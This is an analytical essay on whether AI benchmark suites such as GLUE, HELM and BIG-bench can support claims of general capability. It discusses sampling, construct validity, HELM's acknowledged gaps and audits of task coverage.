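All testing draws conclusions from finite samples. Someone who tosses a coin 1,000 times can estimate how often it lands heads to within about three percentage points, even though they could keep tossing it without limit. The premise that no finite set can represent an open-ended range is therefore false as stated.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its expected score, from 0 to 1, on a task drawn from a probability distribution *Q*. *Q* covers a set of tasks, possibly infinite, and gives the chance of meeting each one. Researchers can estimate generality from a limited number of tasks if they draw them independently from *Q*.

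The definition answers the finiteness argument but doesn't justify the existing suites. Dhar and colleagues themselves reject the assumption that a fixed set of tasks stays representative. In their example, engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo, and the one who optimises for only the first two gets a robot that fails at polo. Someone also has to supply *Q*, which is harder than stating a task population because every task in the population needs a probability.

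They also overstate how quickly the estimate improves. Their derivation has one error term that shrinks as each task gets more items and another that shrinks only as the number of tasks grows, but their final formula merges the two, as if 50 tasks of 1,000 items were 50,000 independent items. A model's score varies from task to task, so more items in the same 50 tasks can't make up for missing tasks. In the museum comparison, adding rooms can help if they are picked at random from a known list, but adding objects to the same rooms soon stops helping.

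Raji and colleagues probably don't rely on finiteness alone either. They approve of benchmarks for speech recognition, although people can utter an unlimited number of sentences. Speech recognition, unlike "language understanding", has a description of the job, so people can check whether the test recordings resemble it. They also criticise GLUE for testing linguistic knowledge and knowledge of the world as if the two had the same scope, because they think the first is fairly self-contained and reusable while the second is open-ended. A better premise would therefore be that no test can represent a range of situations that nobody has specified. This version defeats the open-ended claim that a model is capable even on tasks no one has listed, but it doesn't affect domain claims, however large the domain.

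A stronger version of the objection would rule out almost any evidence of generality. According to *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), no set of benchmarks with specific problems and known answers can be enough to demonstrate generality. That much is right, since no finite evidence can prove a claim about unlimited cases. But the paper also holds that benchmarks are "of no value" for inferring general intelligence from correct answers, because a system can reach them in many other ways.

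This argument goes too far. A system guessing among four options will get ten questions in a row right about once in a million attempts, so ten right answers practically rule out guessing. They don't rule out memorisation, but a tester can check for that with new questions. General ability becomes more probable each time a test rules out another explanation for the right answers, even though no test rules out all of them. Raji and colleagues avoid this problem because they think researchers can investigate broad abilities, and they recommend other methods for doing it.

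### Convenience in later suites

The convenience argument has held up better. MMLU uses questions that students could find for free. BIG-bench collected its tasks from hundreds of contributors, in a larger version of SuperGLUE's open call. Its tasks therefore reflect many more people's interests, but they still aren't based on a shared theory of the ability being tested. HELM is the main exception, since its builders drew up a taxonomy of scenarios to guide their choice of datasets.

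Convenience can also make a long list of benchmarks narrower than it looks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) gives the example of the blog post that launched Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder model. The post reported results on eight coding-related tasks and summarised them as "exceptional performance in both coding and agentic tasks". Five of the eight resemble SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix reported problems in existing software. An average of the eight would give this kind of work 62.5% of the weight.

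The paper proposes a new suite that covers several kinds of work inside a software repository and checks whether skill at one carries over to the others. This is compatible with what Raji and colleagues recommend, though it looks like the opposite. Programmers can list most of what they do in a repository, so a suite builder can see which kinds of work are missing. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends the case for expansion to benchmarks in general, describing more numerous and more diverse benchmarks as necessary for evaluating a wider range of capabilities, but it treats how well they reflect real-world performance as a separate, unsolved problem.

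A convenient sample of tasks may lack what *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls content validity, the coverage of all the important aspects of an ability. A first task on pragmatics would add much more to GLUE's content validity than another inference task would.

Extra tasks solve only part of the problem. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) divide the step from a score to an ability into smaller inferences. One is extrapolation, in which a researcher uses results on one benchmark to infer results on other relevant ones. Researchers can check this by running the models on those benchmarks, so extra tasks provide good evidence for it. Another is conceptualisation, in which a researcher infers the ability itself from benchmark results. Extra tasks help much less here, because this inference mostly depends on arguing that the items and the metric capture what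 the ability involves.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this to ImageNet, the other case in the museum paper. Its categories are less haphazard than the comparison with Grover's museum suggests. ImageNet's builders first picked 1,000 at random from more than 5,000, with small corrections, although they later added 90 breeds of dog to make the test harder. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. In a separate experiment, 16 models kept nearly the same ranking on other image-classification tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models classify images better, but not about how often a model will be right.

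This is good evidence against the strictest form of the convenience argument, because an imperfect selection of categories still ranked the models well. But it covers only image classification. Raji and colleagues were objecting to larger claims, such as that progress on ImageNet was progress towards general-purpose AI, and a stable ranking of image classifiers doesn't support those claims.

Another reply is to make the choice of items matter less. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) estimates a model's capabilities along several dimensions and reports that these estimates rank models robustly whatever the benchmark's mix of items. If this holds up, a suite with too many mathematics questions would no longer distort the comparison. But no statistical method can measure an ability that none of the items require.

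*The Evaluation Trap* (2026) proposes a procedure for deriving test criteria from the theory behind a capability claim, which is closer to what the convenience argument requires. A test of reasoning would have to separate inference that stays valid in new combinations from the completion of familiar patterns. By the paper's own criterion, researchers should drop the procedure if standard benchmarks predict behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well.

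Anyone who makes the convenience argument should accept a similar condition. If tests carefully derived from a theory predicted no better than a mix of available tasks, it would be hard to see what the theory had added. The demand for a theory may also be impossible to meet for now. Dhar and colleagues point out that researchers in several fields still disagree about what intelligence is, and a suite that follows a wrong theory could be worse than one that follows none.

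### Models that were not trained for each task

Raji and colleagues wrote mostly about systems trained for individual tasks. For SuperGLUE's main baseline, Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of BERT on each of the eight tasks, so the average score combined results from eight related systems. Today researchers usually test a single model on the whole suite, so its score is better evidence of general capability.

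This change doesn't answer either argument, since none of their premises is about training. The items are still finite, and suite builders still mostly use what is available. Saxon and colleagues think the mismatch between scores and claims has worsened since systems stopped needing separate training, because developers now claim general intelligence, often based on many limited benchmarks. Even if the evidence has improved, the claims may have grown faster.

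### Saxon and colleagues on aggregation

Saxon and colleagues hold that benchmarks cannot characterise broader capabilities "even when aggregated". To show that a test measures reasoning, a researcher must show that a system could not pass it without reasoning, and they suspect that this may be impossible to prove. Averaging many tests that lack this proof would not supply it. They also object that benchmarks cover too few tasks. They credit HELM with reporting scores for separate scenarios, but regard each of its benchmarks as a tiny view of a much larger "task universe".

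Critics also doubt that generality is the right thing to measure. The cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, solves one kind of economic puzzle faster than capuchins, chimpanzees and orangutans. Someone who built an artificial wrasse would test how it treats the fish it cleans and wouldn't test it on school mathematics.

Similarly, an airline that wants a customer-service agent should test whether the agent follows the airline's policies. Saxon and colleagues suggest having a second language model play difficult customers, such as a child pulling a prank or a panicked, stranded traveller, and checking the agent's replies against fixed rules. Because the conversations are new each time, a model can't pass by memorising them.

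This is good advice for the airline, but it doesn't show that aggregation fails. Saxon and colleagues accept that scores on a narrow benchmark often predict scores on similar tests of the same task. They also cite findings that scores on different mathematics tests correlate usefully and that fewer than 100 items can estimate a model's score on a large multitask benchmark. Results therefore generalise somewhat beyond the items tested. Saxon and colleagues ask how far, and call the future of these methods uncertain, which is more cautious than saying that benchmarks cannot characterise broad capabilities.

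Their own proposal could also lead back to a broad suite. If testers wrote a realistic test for each of several hundred occupations and averaged the results, they would have a large suite with a stated task population, which is what a domain claim needs. Saxon and colleagues come close to suggesting this when they say that most people care about artificial general intelligence because it promises replacements for workers in specific jobs, and ask why researchers don't measure that directly. They worry that there are too many domains to cover, but that is a problem of cost and effort, and it shrinks with each new test.

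### Test items, error analysis and ablation

The first method that Raji and colleagues recommend for testing broad abilities is to design test items systematically. Most benchmarks sample their items from a larger dataset, so whatever is common in the dataset is common in the test. A systematic test starts from a list of item types and includes examples of each.

GLUE's diagnostic set is of this kind, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Wang and colleagues began with a list of linguistic phenomena, looked for sentences to illustrate each one, and edited them slightly to make pairs. One pair is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". The shorter sentence implies the longer one, but not the reverse. The two sentences share most of their words, so a model that relies on word overlap will do badly.

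Systems could rank differently on the diagnostic set than on the average. The best system that Wang and colleagues trained jointly on all tasks averaged 70.0 on the nine scored tasks, while the same design trained separately on each task averaged 66.5. On the diagnostic set, joint training scored 22 and separate training scored 28. They thought that joint training had probably interfered with the one inference task whose classifier they used for the diagnostic set. The reversal may therefore be weak evidence about language understanding as such, but anyone who read only the leaderboard average would have missed it.

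Error analysis means studying a system's mistakes to find patterns. It might show that a sentiment classifier often misjudges sarcastic text, or that a translation system often gets negation wrong, which standard translation metrics detect poorly. Raji and colleagues also recommend splitting results by group. An audit of facial-analysis systems found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women, a difference that the overall figures had hidden.

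In ablation, researchers remove parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. Outsiders can't do this when a developer keeps a model and its training data private, but they can remove parts of the test. Wang and colleagues did so for the diagnostic set by training two classifiers that were given only the second sentence of each pair. The classifiers scored 32.7% and 36.4%, close to chance with three possible answers, so the second sentence alone doesn't reveal the answer.

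All these methods are as finite as a benchmark, and someone still has to choose what to look for. Wang and colleagues listed phenomena they believed were interesting and important, relying on judgement rather than theory. The finiteness argument doesn't undermine these methods, because researchers use them to find where a system fails, and a few clear failures can refute a claim of general competence that thousands of passes could not prove. The detailed results don't allow quick comparisons between systems. Raji and colleagues consider this an advantage, but a buyer choosing among twenty models would probably disagree.

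*Line Goes Up?* (2025) applies this approach to language models. It argues that benchmark performance is a highly unsuitable measure of generalisable competence, and that adversarial test items and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, provide better evidence. From that evidence, it concludes that models lack robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks. That conclusion dates from February 2025, and models have improved greatly since, so researchers would need to repeat the tests before applying it to current ones.

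*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes purpose-built tasks in constructed languages that were difficult for models that had done well on established tests of reasoning and language understanding. The paper regards abstraction that is sensitive to meaning as a necessary part of much of what people call reasoning, so it rejects the explanation that the new tasks measure something else. It concludes that at least some of the established benchmarks probably lack construct validity.

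Yet the paper's main thesis, stated in its full title, is that language models do show abstraction that works through meaning. The same tasks can therefore be evidence both of gaps in the benchmarks and of the models' abilities. The paper presents its constructed languages as a demonstration that creative task design can reveal such gaps, and does not recommend them as new benchmarks.

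## What holistic suites say about their own gaps

Some suite builders accept much of the museum criticism but still build large suites. They think researchers should test as broadly as they can and then state publicly what they left out. HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), is the most thorough attempt to do this. In *Language Models are Changing AI*, the November 2022 post announcing HELM, Bommasani, Liang and Lee give broad coverage and "recognition of incompleteness" together as the first requirement of a holistic evaluation. They concede that nobody can consider every use of a language model, which is close to the premise of the finiteness argument, but they conclude only that a suite should come with a list of its major gaps.

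### How HELM's builders chose what to test

Liang and colleagues first described everything they might test and then chose part of it, so that the suite's omissions would be visible. Most suite builders start with datasets instead.

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" takes its list of possible tasks from the subject areas of a major 2022 conference on language research, using the standard tasks in each, from grammatical parsing to image captioning. It describes the domain of a text by its genre, when someone wrote it, and who wrote it or whom it is about. One possible scenario is answering questions about present-day English clinical notes by doctors. Another is detecting toxic Arabic tweets from Egypt.

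"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" drops tasks, such as translation, that do not suit English, text-only models, and keeps those it considers user-facing. It adds miscellaneous text classification to the remaining five tasks and covers the six with 16 core scenarios.

| Task | Core scenarios | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 9 | Google searches, stories, conversations, exams, science facts, everyday situations and common misconceptions |
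| Information retrieval | 2 | Web pages |
| Summarisation | 2 | News articles |
| Sentiment analysis | 1 | Film reviews |
| Toxicity detection | 1 | Reader comments on news sites |
| Miscellaneous classification | 1 | Eleven practical tasks, such as sorting bank customers' queries |

Question answering has a good variety of sources, but the other tasks have little. Testing every combination of six tasks, ten genres, five groups of writers and three time periods would have been impractical, requiring 900 scenarios in English alone. Liang and colleagues therefore tried to cover tasks, domains and varieties of English separately. They acknowledge that this can hide failures that occur only in combination. For example, a model might detect toxic comments on news sites and handle African American English, yet misjudge comments written in African American English.

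"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" draws its metrics from a list of 32 qualities that people want in an AI system, including privacy, creativity and legality, collected from the subject lists of AI conferences. It leaves out those that an outsider can't measure by sending text to a model and reading its output. The seven that remain are accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

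Measuring several qualities on the same scenario sometimes revealed differences that accuracy alone did not show. On toxicity detection, Meta's OPT model was right about 51.3% of comments that mentioned Black people and 50.8% of comments that mentioned White people. It seemed to treat the two groups about equally, though it did little better than guessing, which gives 50%. The researchers then made small changes to each comment, such as misspellings, and counted the model's worst result for each one. Accuracy fell to 8.8% on comments that mentioned Black people and 24.3% on those that mentioned White people.

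Liang and colleagues measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of 16 scenarios and seven metrics. Most of the other 14 make no sense, because a model that only picks an answer from a list writes no text that could be toxic. They left out the rest because they doubted the measurement would be valid.

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" tested 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions, with five solved examples in each prompt where the task allowed it. Afterwards, models had results on 96.0% of the core scenarios. Including 26 further scenarios that isolate particular skills and risks, the evaluation took 4,939 runs, cost about $38,000 in commercial model access and used 19,500 hours of GPU time.

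### The gaps that HELM's builders listed

The HELM paper has a section on missing scenarios, metrics, targeted evaluations, models and methods of adapting a model to a task. Liang and colleagues call the section's priorities deeply subjective.

The missing scenarios are HELM's most consequential gap if it is read as a measure of general capability. The first version had no medical, financial, educational or customer-service text and did not cover languages other than English. It had no way to compare results for older and younger writers or for richer and poorer ones, and it left out newer commercial uses such as writing advertising copy and emails. Liang and colleagues call the omission of one task, turning structured data into text, an oversight.

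"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" calls for measures of user experience, of whether a model can show where its information came from, and of whether it handles language in a humanlike way. It also acknowledges weaknesses in the metrics it does use. Its measures of social bias are largely unverified, and it scores toxicity with an automated tool, Perspective API, despite the tool's known flaws.

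HELM's targeted evaluations did not test planning or whether models could help with spam and fraud. They also omitted pragmatics, which Raji and colleagues had already found missing from GLUE. Google and DeepMind had not given outsiders access to several prominent models, including PaLM and Chinchilla, so HELM left them out. Liang and colleagues added that some products may run on undisclosed language models, which no evaluator can test.

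The last gap was in how they used the models. They gave every model short, generic prompts, and did not ask for step-by-step reasoning or train the models further on each task. They warned that better methods could raise the scores and might change the findings. Researchers soon adopted step-by-step prompting for mathematics tests, so the 2022 mathematics scores probably understate what those models could do.

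### Doubts about the results themselves

Besides listing missing scenarios, Liang and colleagues discuss whether the included ones measure what they are supposed to, in the paper's limitations. They note that the creators of every dataset had some process for checking quality, but that the field has no common standard for deciding whether a dataset is valid. They write that HELM's usefulness is "contingent on" the assumption that its datasets are valid. They did not establish construct validity, and they asked others to investigate it.

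HELM's own results gave reason to doubt one of its metrics. It scored summaries partly by their word overlap with reference summaries in two standard news datasets, but people rated those references as worse than the summaries the language models wrote. According to Bommasani and colleagues, models trained on these datasets seemed to do well on the automatic metrics, but people preferred the summaries from models that had seen only a few examples. A high score could therefore mean that a model had learned to imitate mediocre summaries.

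Liang and colleagues also accept that some of their comparisons may not be statistically significant. They ran each test three times with different solved examples and used at most 1,000 items per scenario. For a model that gets half of 1,000 items right, the random choice of items alone gives a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. A two-point difference between models on one scenario may therefore be due to chance.

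Contamination, in which a model's training data includes test items, was harder to deal with. Developers had published little about their training data, so Liang and colleagues could only collect the known cases. They say it is still largely unclear how many models are affected and how badly. Adding test items from the same dataset doesn't help, because a model that has seen the dataset's answers will still score too high.

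They also decline to propose a way to combine a model's results into one number. When two models are compared, each is nearly always better on some scenarios and metrics, so any ranking depends on how those scenarios and metrics are weighted. They do not think any weighting could suit everyone, but they defend single numbers as practical simplifications, like gross domestic product or calories.

These caveats lead to the advice that someone choosing a model should first decide which scenarios and metrics resemble the intended use, then prioritize those results. A model that scores poorly overall may still be the right choice. The example given is GPT-J, a small open model that did not score particularly well but is cheap to run and easy to train further.

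### Extrapolation in BIG-bench

BIG-bench had a different aim, stated in its paper's title, which was to extrapolate the capabilities of language models as well as quantify them. Its tasks suit extrapolation better than HELM's in one respect, because the best models of 2022 scored low on them, which left a lot of room for later models to improve.

A score on 204 tasks is an uncertain guide to performance on tasks outside the suite. Extrapolating to future models also requires that the relationship between a model's score and something measurable, such as its size, continue to hold.

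In HELM's results, larger models were reliably more accurate than smaller ones in the same family, but across all 30 models, size was not a good predictor of accuracy on any scenario. Anthropic's model, with 52 billion parameters, was among the three most accurate, and a Microsoft and NVIDIA model ten times as large was second. Anthropic had trained its model with human feedback to follow instructions, which probably explains much of why it did so well for its size. Predictions based on size alone would have missed the effect of this new training method.

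Bommasani and colleagues called HELM's findings a snapshot, said that what was true then might not be true the next day, and made no forecast for future models. Avoiding forecasts is safer, but it makes HELM less useful for predicting what next year's models will do.

Readers can also see HELM's gaps more easily than BIG-bench's. BIG-bench's contributors had no prior list of what the suite should cover, so readers can't check its tasks against one to find what is missing. HELM's software can run all of the BIG-bench tasks and adds metrics other than accuracy. This makes HELM larger, but it doesn't place the added tasks in HELM's taxonomy.

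### One dataset for sentiment analysis

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, regards HELM as one of the better large benchmarks and uses it to show what is wrong with the rest. The main example is sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), which HELM tested with a single dataset of IMDB film reviews. People also express approval and disappointment in complaints to banks, posts about politics and restaurant reviews, where they use different words. Burden calls the test "narrow but very dense". The summarisation test has the same problem, because both of its datasets consist of news.

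The density comes from contrast sets, in which researchers make a small edit to a review that reverses its meaning. Burden imagines a system that cannot judge sentiment but identifies the film, looks up its average rating online, and answers "positive" if the rating is high. It might do quite well on the original reviews, but it would fail on the edited ones because the film and its rating stay the same while the right answer changes. GLM, from Tsinghua University, was one of the most accurate models on the original reviews, but its accuracy dropped by more than 8% on the contrast set.

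The best reply comes from the HELM paper, in which Liang and colleagues admit that they included only one sentiment dataset because they lacked the engineering resources to implement more. They picked IMDB because it had a contrast set, which let them test robustness in a way that was otherwise difficult. They say that sentiment analysis is more varied than this and ask others to add datasets from areas where people use it. Burden credits them with disclosing this gap but attributes the single dataset to the effort of writing contrast sets, although other researchers had already written the one for IMDB. With a fixed budget, Liang and colleagues had to choose between testing one kind of text carefully and testing several kinds superficially, and either choice leaves a gap.

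I expect the reply to satisfy someone who asks whether HELM's builders acted reasonably, but the score is still misnamed. "Sentiment in English film reviews" would be accurate, while "sentiment analysis" implies a transfer to other texts that nobody tested. Results elsewhere in HELM show that such transfer can fail. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model overall and did consistently well on most of the eleven miscellaneous classification tasks. But on one of them, screening papers for a review of charitable giving, it scored 40.8%, while several weaker models scored 97.5%. The prompt format may explain part of this gap, but a reader could not have predicted it from the other ten tasks.

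Burden has a deeper objection, which would apply even if HELM had ten sentiment datasets. He distinguishes evaluations that report performance on a test from those that estimate the underlying capability and how demanding each item is. The first kind can show that one model beats another, but it can't predict whether a model will succeed on a new item or explain why it failed on an old one. Adding datasets improves coverage only slowly, because the number of items needed to cover a space of tasks grows exponentially with the number of features that vary. With ten values for each feature, three features give 1,000 combinations and six give a million.

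Burden thinks that testers should find out which features of a text make its sentiment hard to judge, and measure how well models cope with each. If this worked, they would not need a dataset for every subject. But it requires a good theory of what makes items difficult, and Burden acknowledges that this is harder than averaging scores. Until someone has such a theory for sentiment, a second dataset would still be useful as an easy way to check whether models rank the same on another subject as they do on film reviews.

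### What a list of gaps achieves

Of the four claims, HELM's taxonomy moves a reader away from the open-ended one and towards a domain claim. The reader can say that a model did well at six kinds of text task in English, rather than that it is good at language. The taxonomy also makes the claim easier to criticise, because a critic can point to a missing genre or group of speakers without first working out what the suite was supposed to cover.

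HELM does not fully support a domain claim, though. Its 16 scenarios are not a random sample from its taxonomy, and the combinations in the taxonomy are not weighted by how common or important they are, so the results can't be used to calculate a model's average performance across the whole space. Liang and colleagues don't attempt this, and their advice to choose the relevant scenarios implies that most readers don't need it.

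A list of gaps can also direct later work. By the end of 2025 the Stanford group and its partners had filled several of the gaps HELM had listed. The software's documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists papers that extend the approach to medical tasks, images and audio, and mentions a leaderboard for finance. Other groups would probably have built medical benchmarks anyway, so these extensions are weak evidence that the list prompted the work, but they do show that the builders knew what their suite lacked.

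HELM's list of missing scenarios can include only what its taxonomy allows people to name. HELM took its tasks from an academic conference and was released before ChatGPT. Neither its table of tasks nor its list of missing scenarios mentions a model that uses software tools for hours to complete a project, which is now a common kind of test. The HELM paper acknowledges this kind of failure in general terms, stating that nobody will be able to conceive of the full range of tasks "until we see technology that makes us consider these tasks".

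Listing a suite's gaps creates a small risk that readers will assume it covers everything else. A hospital manager who saw in HELM's 2022 list that it had no clinical text would have known not to rely on it. A software company that found no relevant gap in the same list might have wrongly concluded that HELM covered its work. Readers should treat such a list as the minimum set of gaps.

A further weakness is that the list of gaps stays in the paper while people quote the score elsewhere, so even some basic facts about a test get lost. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) explains that both HELM and its lighter successor used only five of MMLU's 57 subjects, to save money and time. The five are abstract algebra, chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. They vary a lot but don't include law or medicine, and someone who sees "MMLU" beside a score has no reason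 to suspect that these subjects were left out.

The suite's builders could make disclaimers more likely to be repeated with the scores by including them in the results. A score labelled with its domain, or a blank cell where a metric is missing, is harder to lose than a paragraph in the eleventh section of a long paper. HELM's table of scenarios and metrics already works this way, but reducing the table to one number removes the blanks.

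### Later leaderboards and the end of updates

Liang and colleagues intended HELM to be a "living benchmark" that the community would keep updating with new scenarios, metrics and models. This plan made their admission of gaps in HELM more convincing.

HELM Lite, from December 2023, had about ten scenarios and tested only capabilities. It added medicine, law and translation, but removed much of what had made the original HELM holistic. The team dropped calibration because many newer commercial models no longer provided the probabilities they assign to answers, and information retrieval because it was too expensive. They also stopped testing robustness and fairness, reasoning that their simple measures of both correlated well with accuracy.

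That last decision saved money but made exceptions harder to find. In 2022 the Microsoft and NVIDIA model was the third most accurate on NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, with 72.6%. Small changes to the text, such as typos, reduced its score to 38.9%. The correlation across models was strong then too, but a leaderboard that reported only accuracy would have ranked this model highly without showing the problem.

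The HELM Lite team listed safety, instruction following, dialogue, and images and other media as things their suite did not cover. They also told readers not to over-interpret its rankings "(or the rankings of any benchmark!)". GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, ranked below GPT-4 because it was worse at following instructions about answer format, and the team penalised correct answers in the wrong format. This weakness would matter to a company whose programs read the answers, but not to a person chatting with the model.

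By contrast, *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) introduced a newer general leaderboard with one dataset for each of five capabilities. It described how the datasets were chosen and scored but did not list missing capabilities. A short post has less room for caveats than a long paper, and the prompts and model answers were still public. Even so, the same research group's disclaimers had become much less extensive in less than two and a half years.

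More specialised leaderboards followed, including one for long inputs in September 2025, according to Stanford CRFM. An Arabic leaderboard came three months later and addressed one of the clearest gaps in the 2022 list. The team built it with the company Arabic.AI, whose own model ranked first, and left out models whose step-by-step reasoning can't be switched off. This excluded some of the strongest kinds of model available at the time, so the ranking shows less about the best AI for Arabic than its title suggests. A June 2026 correction to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) explains that the first version left out the accompanying passages when it tested models on some questions about a text. Fixing this bug changed some scores slightly.

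HELM had entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, two days before that correction. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers will look after the software as best they can, but will add no new features to it and no new evaluations to the leaderboards. They will still accept contributions of notable models and scenarios to the software. Anyone can therefore run HELM on a new model, but the official leaderboards won't include the results.

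HELM will not have official results for models released since June 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which brings back part of the problem it was meant to solve, the lack of common tests. Anyone who wants to compare these models on HELM's scenarios must run the tests themselves. The maintainers warn that some scenarios may break as companies withdraw old models or change their APIs, and recommend checking that each one still works before using it.

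## Which tasks broad suites cover and which they miss

HELM lists what it leaves out, but readers can't tell from such a list how much the missing tasks would change the score. To estimate that, they need to know how HELM chose the tasks it includes.

### Random draws and one-sided samples

A claim about a whole domain is easiest to support when a suite's builders draw their tasks at random from that domain, because the error of the average then shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. If a model's scores on single tasks typically differ from its average by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error is about 0.09 for 5 tasks, 0.05 for 16 and 0.01 for 400. The size of the domain hardly matters, and the error for 16 tasks is about the same whether the domain contains a thousand tasks or a million.

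Adding tasks to a suite doesn't correct the bias from sampling only some kinds of task. Suppose half the tasks in a population are done alone at a computer and half involve dealing with people. A model averages 0.9 on the first half and 0.4 on the second, so its true average is 0.65. If the builders draw only from the first half, the suite's average approaches 0.9 as they add tasks. With 400 tasks, the random error is only 0.01, but the score is 0.25 too high. A suite of 16 tasks drawn at random from the whole population would be more accurate, typically missing by about 0.08.

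The large suite's results would not reveal the problem. Its error bars would be narrow because they reflect only the variation among the tasks its builders included.

A suite that includes too many tasks of one kind is easier to correct than one that omits a kind entirely. Suppose a model scores 0.90 on one half of the task population and 0.40 on the other. If 80% of a suite's tasks came from the first half, the model would score 0.80. Someone who knew the real split could average each half separately, weight them equally and recover the population score of 0.65. This correction requires a description of the population and some tasks from every part of it. Coverage audits supply the description and count how many test items fall into each part.

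The error formula also assumes that tasks are independent, which is often false. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed results for more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and found that some items remained related even after they accounted for the abilities the items were supposed to share. Related items give less information than the same number of independent ones. For example, if the errors on 100 items have a pairwise correlation of 0.05, the items give about as much information as 17 independent ones.

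### How benchmark builders choose their items

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and recorded how their builders chose items. Only 7.0% of the benchmarks relied entirely on random sampling, and 17.1% used it at least in part. Another 12.3% took all their items from datasets that were easy to get. The most common approach, used at least in part by 55.2%, was to define a set of possible tasks and deliberately pick items from it. That can produce good coverage, but it depends on the builders' judgement about what matters.

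Random samples often come from a narrow source. One benchmark tests whether models can rewrite informal text as academic prose, using passages drawn at random from the research database Semantic Scholar. These passages may represent that database well but not everything people ask models to rewrite.

Test items that are convenient to collect can also be systematically easier than the tasks they are meant to represent. The AIME mathematics competition, often cited in model release announcements, bans calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well a model handles large numbers, and adding more AIME problems to the test wouldn't change that.

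The review's best-known figure is that 53.4% of the benchmarks came with some evidence of construct validity, but the standard for evidence was low. A paper could meet it by using real programming problems, or by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures are approximate because one expert coded most of the papers alone and agreement on the double-checked papers was only moderate. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Such benchmarks now make up much of the best-known composite indices.

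### Parts of a skill that nobody tests

A benchmark named for a skill can leave out parts of that skill. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a poetry benchmark that never asks for a haiku. The paper presents a search tool that covers about 70,000 items from more than 20 suites. A user describes a purpose in ordinary words, and a language model writes a few example questions to match. The tool then searches for items similar in meaning to those questions, and another model removes the obviously irrelevant results.

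To look for gaps, they wrote six versions of each of 20 broad skills, with the versions differing in one respect. When the skill was writing a function in a given programming language, the judge model rated 86.7% of the retrieved items relevant for Python, 74.1% for C++, 28.6% for Java and 10.0% for Go. The share varied less for stories, from 75.9% for fantasy to 51.7% for historical fiction. A "code generation" score on these suites therefore mostly measures Python and C++, and a company that writes its software in Go would learn little from it.

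The exact percentages are uncertain because they reflect what the tool found, which may differ from what the suites contain. The judge also overrated relevance on one group of searches, giving an average of 0.88 where people gave 0.58. However, a simple keyword search produced the same pattern, so the search method probably didn't create it.

Diddee and colleagues also found that items on the same topic can rank models differently. They tested eight models on BIG-bench's multiple-choice questions about Hindu religion and on related passage-completion items from HellaSwag. Some of the best models on the first set were nearly the worst on the second. The sample is small, but the result suggests that auditing a suite by topic alone can overstate its coverage. Two tasks about Hinduism may differ as much as tasks in different subjects if one tests recall and the other requires a plausible ending.

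Another method finds gaps without anyone having to think of them beforehand. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into many separate concepts, to record which concepts come up as the model processes ten benchmarks. Most came up rarely, and the few that came up constantly dominate the average score. One of the ten most covered concepts was discussion of English Premier League football, especially the Manchester teams, while concepts to do with the AI's own knowledge and thinking were among the least covered. Uneven coverage isn't always a fault, since few people need equal coverage of every concept, but the emphasis on Manchester football seems unlikely to be deliberate.

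### Audits against lists of jobs

For claims about work, the US government database O\*NET already describes the population of tasks, breaking more than 1,000 occupations down into tasks and activities. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) used it to audit 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, for agents, which are AI systems that take actions in an environment such as a web browser. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to work domains and skills, and people who checked 90 of the matches agreed with about nine in ten.

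The number of tasks in a benchmark turned out to be a poor guide to its coverage:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Share of work domains covered |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval (professional work) | 220 | 47.8% |
| OfficeBench (office software) | 300 | 39.1% |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 2,294 | 13.0% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 12,251 | 8.7% |
| All 43 together | 72,342 | 56.5% |

GDPval covers more than five times as many domains as WebShop, with less than 2% as many tasks. All 43 benchmarks together cover only about nine percentage points more than GDPval alone.

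The tests in release announcements lean towards science and mathematics, and agent benchmarks lean even more heavily towards programming. Most of the agent tasks belong to the computing and mathematical domain, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the tasks and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, so an agent could attempt much of it. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this imbalance to convenience, because a program can check whether code runs but not whether a manager made a good decision.

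Tasks can reasonably be weighted by criteria other than employment. Better software speeds up work in other fields, for example, which is a reason to give programming more weight than its share of jobs would suggest. But that doesn't justify leaving legal work almost untested and then calling the average a measure of general ability at work.

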